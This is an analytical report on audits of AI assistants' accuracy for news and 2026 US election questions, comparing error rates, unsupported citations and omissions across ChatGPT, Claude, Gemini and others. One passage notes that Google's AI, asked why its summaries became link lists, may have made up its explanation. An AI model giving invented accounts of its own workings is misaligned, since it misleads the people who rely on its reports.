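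AI assistants also make many errors on ordinary news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports in its own *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases.

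The study was broad enough that the problem is unlikely to be confined to one language or product. But the 45% covers several kinds of fault, and there is no comparison with the same assistants without search, so the figure shows that errors remain but not that search caused them. The EBU and BBC also have an interest in the result, and they use the report to call for more control over how AI companies use publishers' work. The study followed a smaller one by the BBC, and EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research regularly.

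### Fewer wrong answers, more unsupported ones

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, offer a clearer before-and-after comparison. A company called Oumi tested them when they ran on Gemini 2 and again after Google moved them to Gemini 3. The Decoder reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. These figures give the following results per 100 questions:

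| | Wrong | Right, with full support from the links | Right, without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 | 15 | 54 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 | 9 | 40 | 51 |

The newer version gives six fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but about 20 more right answers that lack full support. It is better for someone who only wants the answer but worse for someone who wants to confirm it from the links, which is now possible for 40 questions per 100 instead of 54.

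Magesh and colleagues would count a correct answer as a hallucination if its source doesn't support it. If every answer without full support met their definition, the hallucination rate would have risen from 46% to 60% while accuracy improved. That is an upper bound, because a page can support most of an answer but not all of it.

Of the product audits, this one comes closest to showing errors shifting from one kind to another. But Google replaced the whole model, so the shift may have nothing to do with any effort to reduce fabrication. Gemini 3 may store more facts and answer from memory more often, adding links that are merely related to the subject. Google disputes the study's findings.

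### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several audits of chatbots. The largest tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and three Google products with questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions about 63 close races. Gardner (2026) summarizes the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The products gave about 152,000 answers with nearly 1.6 million citations, about ten per answer.

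In an October audit sample, 13.9% of AI answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the errors were serious enough that a voter might miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three answers to these questions, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The audit did not test the products without search, so it shows only that errors remained.

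The products answered voting questions less often in Spanish than in English. In Spanish, 32% of the results were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The official voting rules are the same in both languages. How often a product fails to answer in English is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail in Spanish, although the Spanish test used only four questions in three states.

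The Washington Post asked six chatbots for a guide to every race at an address in each US county, and counted missing answers as well as wrong ones (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% didn't name the congressional district, and 22% of those that did (about 11% of all guides) named the wrong one. About 41% of all guides named the right district.

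ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes about districts, but only because they usually didn't name one. Claude and Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than 20% of addresses. Since every voter has a House race on the ballot, a guide without the district is incomplete, but less harmful than one that lists candidates the voter can't vote for.

OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election data, but the chatbots still made errors. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude named two candidates for state office in Wyoming as rivals for a US Senate seat. Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to voter-guide websites that appeared to be AI-generated. One such site placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district, and despite OpenAI's partnership, ChatGPT cited the site and repeated the mistake.

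Most of the companies replied to the Post by describing their safeguards:

- Anthropic pointed to a new partnership with Democracy Works that brings official voting information into conversations on Claude.ai.
- OpenAI mentioned its own partnership with Democracy Works and said it fixes errors when it learns of them.
- Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data.
- Microsoft said it was looking into the results.
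- Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and had paused the assistant's ability to make voter guides.

Amazon's response eliminates the errors by removing the service, which also reduces coverage to zero. Anthropic's reply raises a problem for auditors. If a safeguard works only in a company's own app, testing the same model outside that app may not show what ordinary users see.

Some evidence points towards real improvement. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds. In September and October 2025, it found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it found no errors in either product's responses. The comparison is not exact, because the second round covered three states instead of six, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

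Part of Google's improvement came from replacing its summaries of election topics with lists of links, which it began doing around 2 February. All 79 responses collected through one test account were lists, as were many of the other responses. A bare list makes no factual claims, so it can't contain a factual error, but voters also can't learn the registration deadline from it. The summaries had mentioned the state's official election site 55.6% of the time, whereas the lists came with no text recommending it. When States United asked Google's AI about the change, it gave reducing hallucinations as one reason and making search more profitable as another. This is weak evidence of Google's motives, since the model could have made up the explanation.

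ChatGPT still wrote full answers in the second round, so it didn't improve by replacing answers with links. But its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete in 88.9% of cases, and States United counted omissions separately from errors. If omissions were just as common in the first round, ChatGPT improved, but if they were rarer, it replaced false statements with omissions.

Other election tests found very different error rates. In early 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of the models' answers inaccurate, including a statement by Llama 2 that Californians can vote by text message. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. When the study also counted bias and poor choice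 of sources, the failure rate was 90%.

These figures don't form a trend, because the researchers asked different questions and counted different faults. ChatGPT had an error rate of zero in States United's second round and about 10% on Gardner's voting questions eight months later. The chatbot may have become less accurate, but the later questions may also have been harder, or rules and deadlines may have changed as the election approached. Researchers would have to repeat the same questions to distinguish between these explanations.
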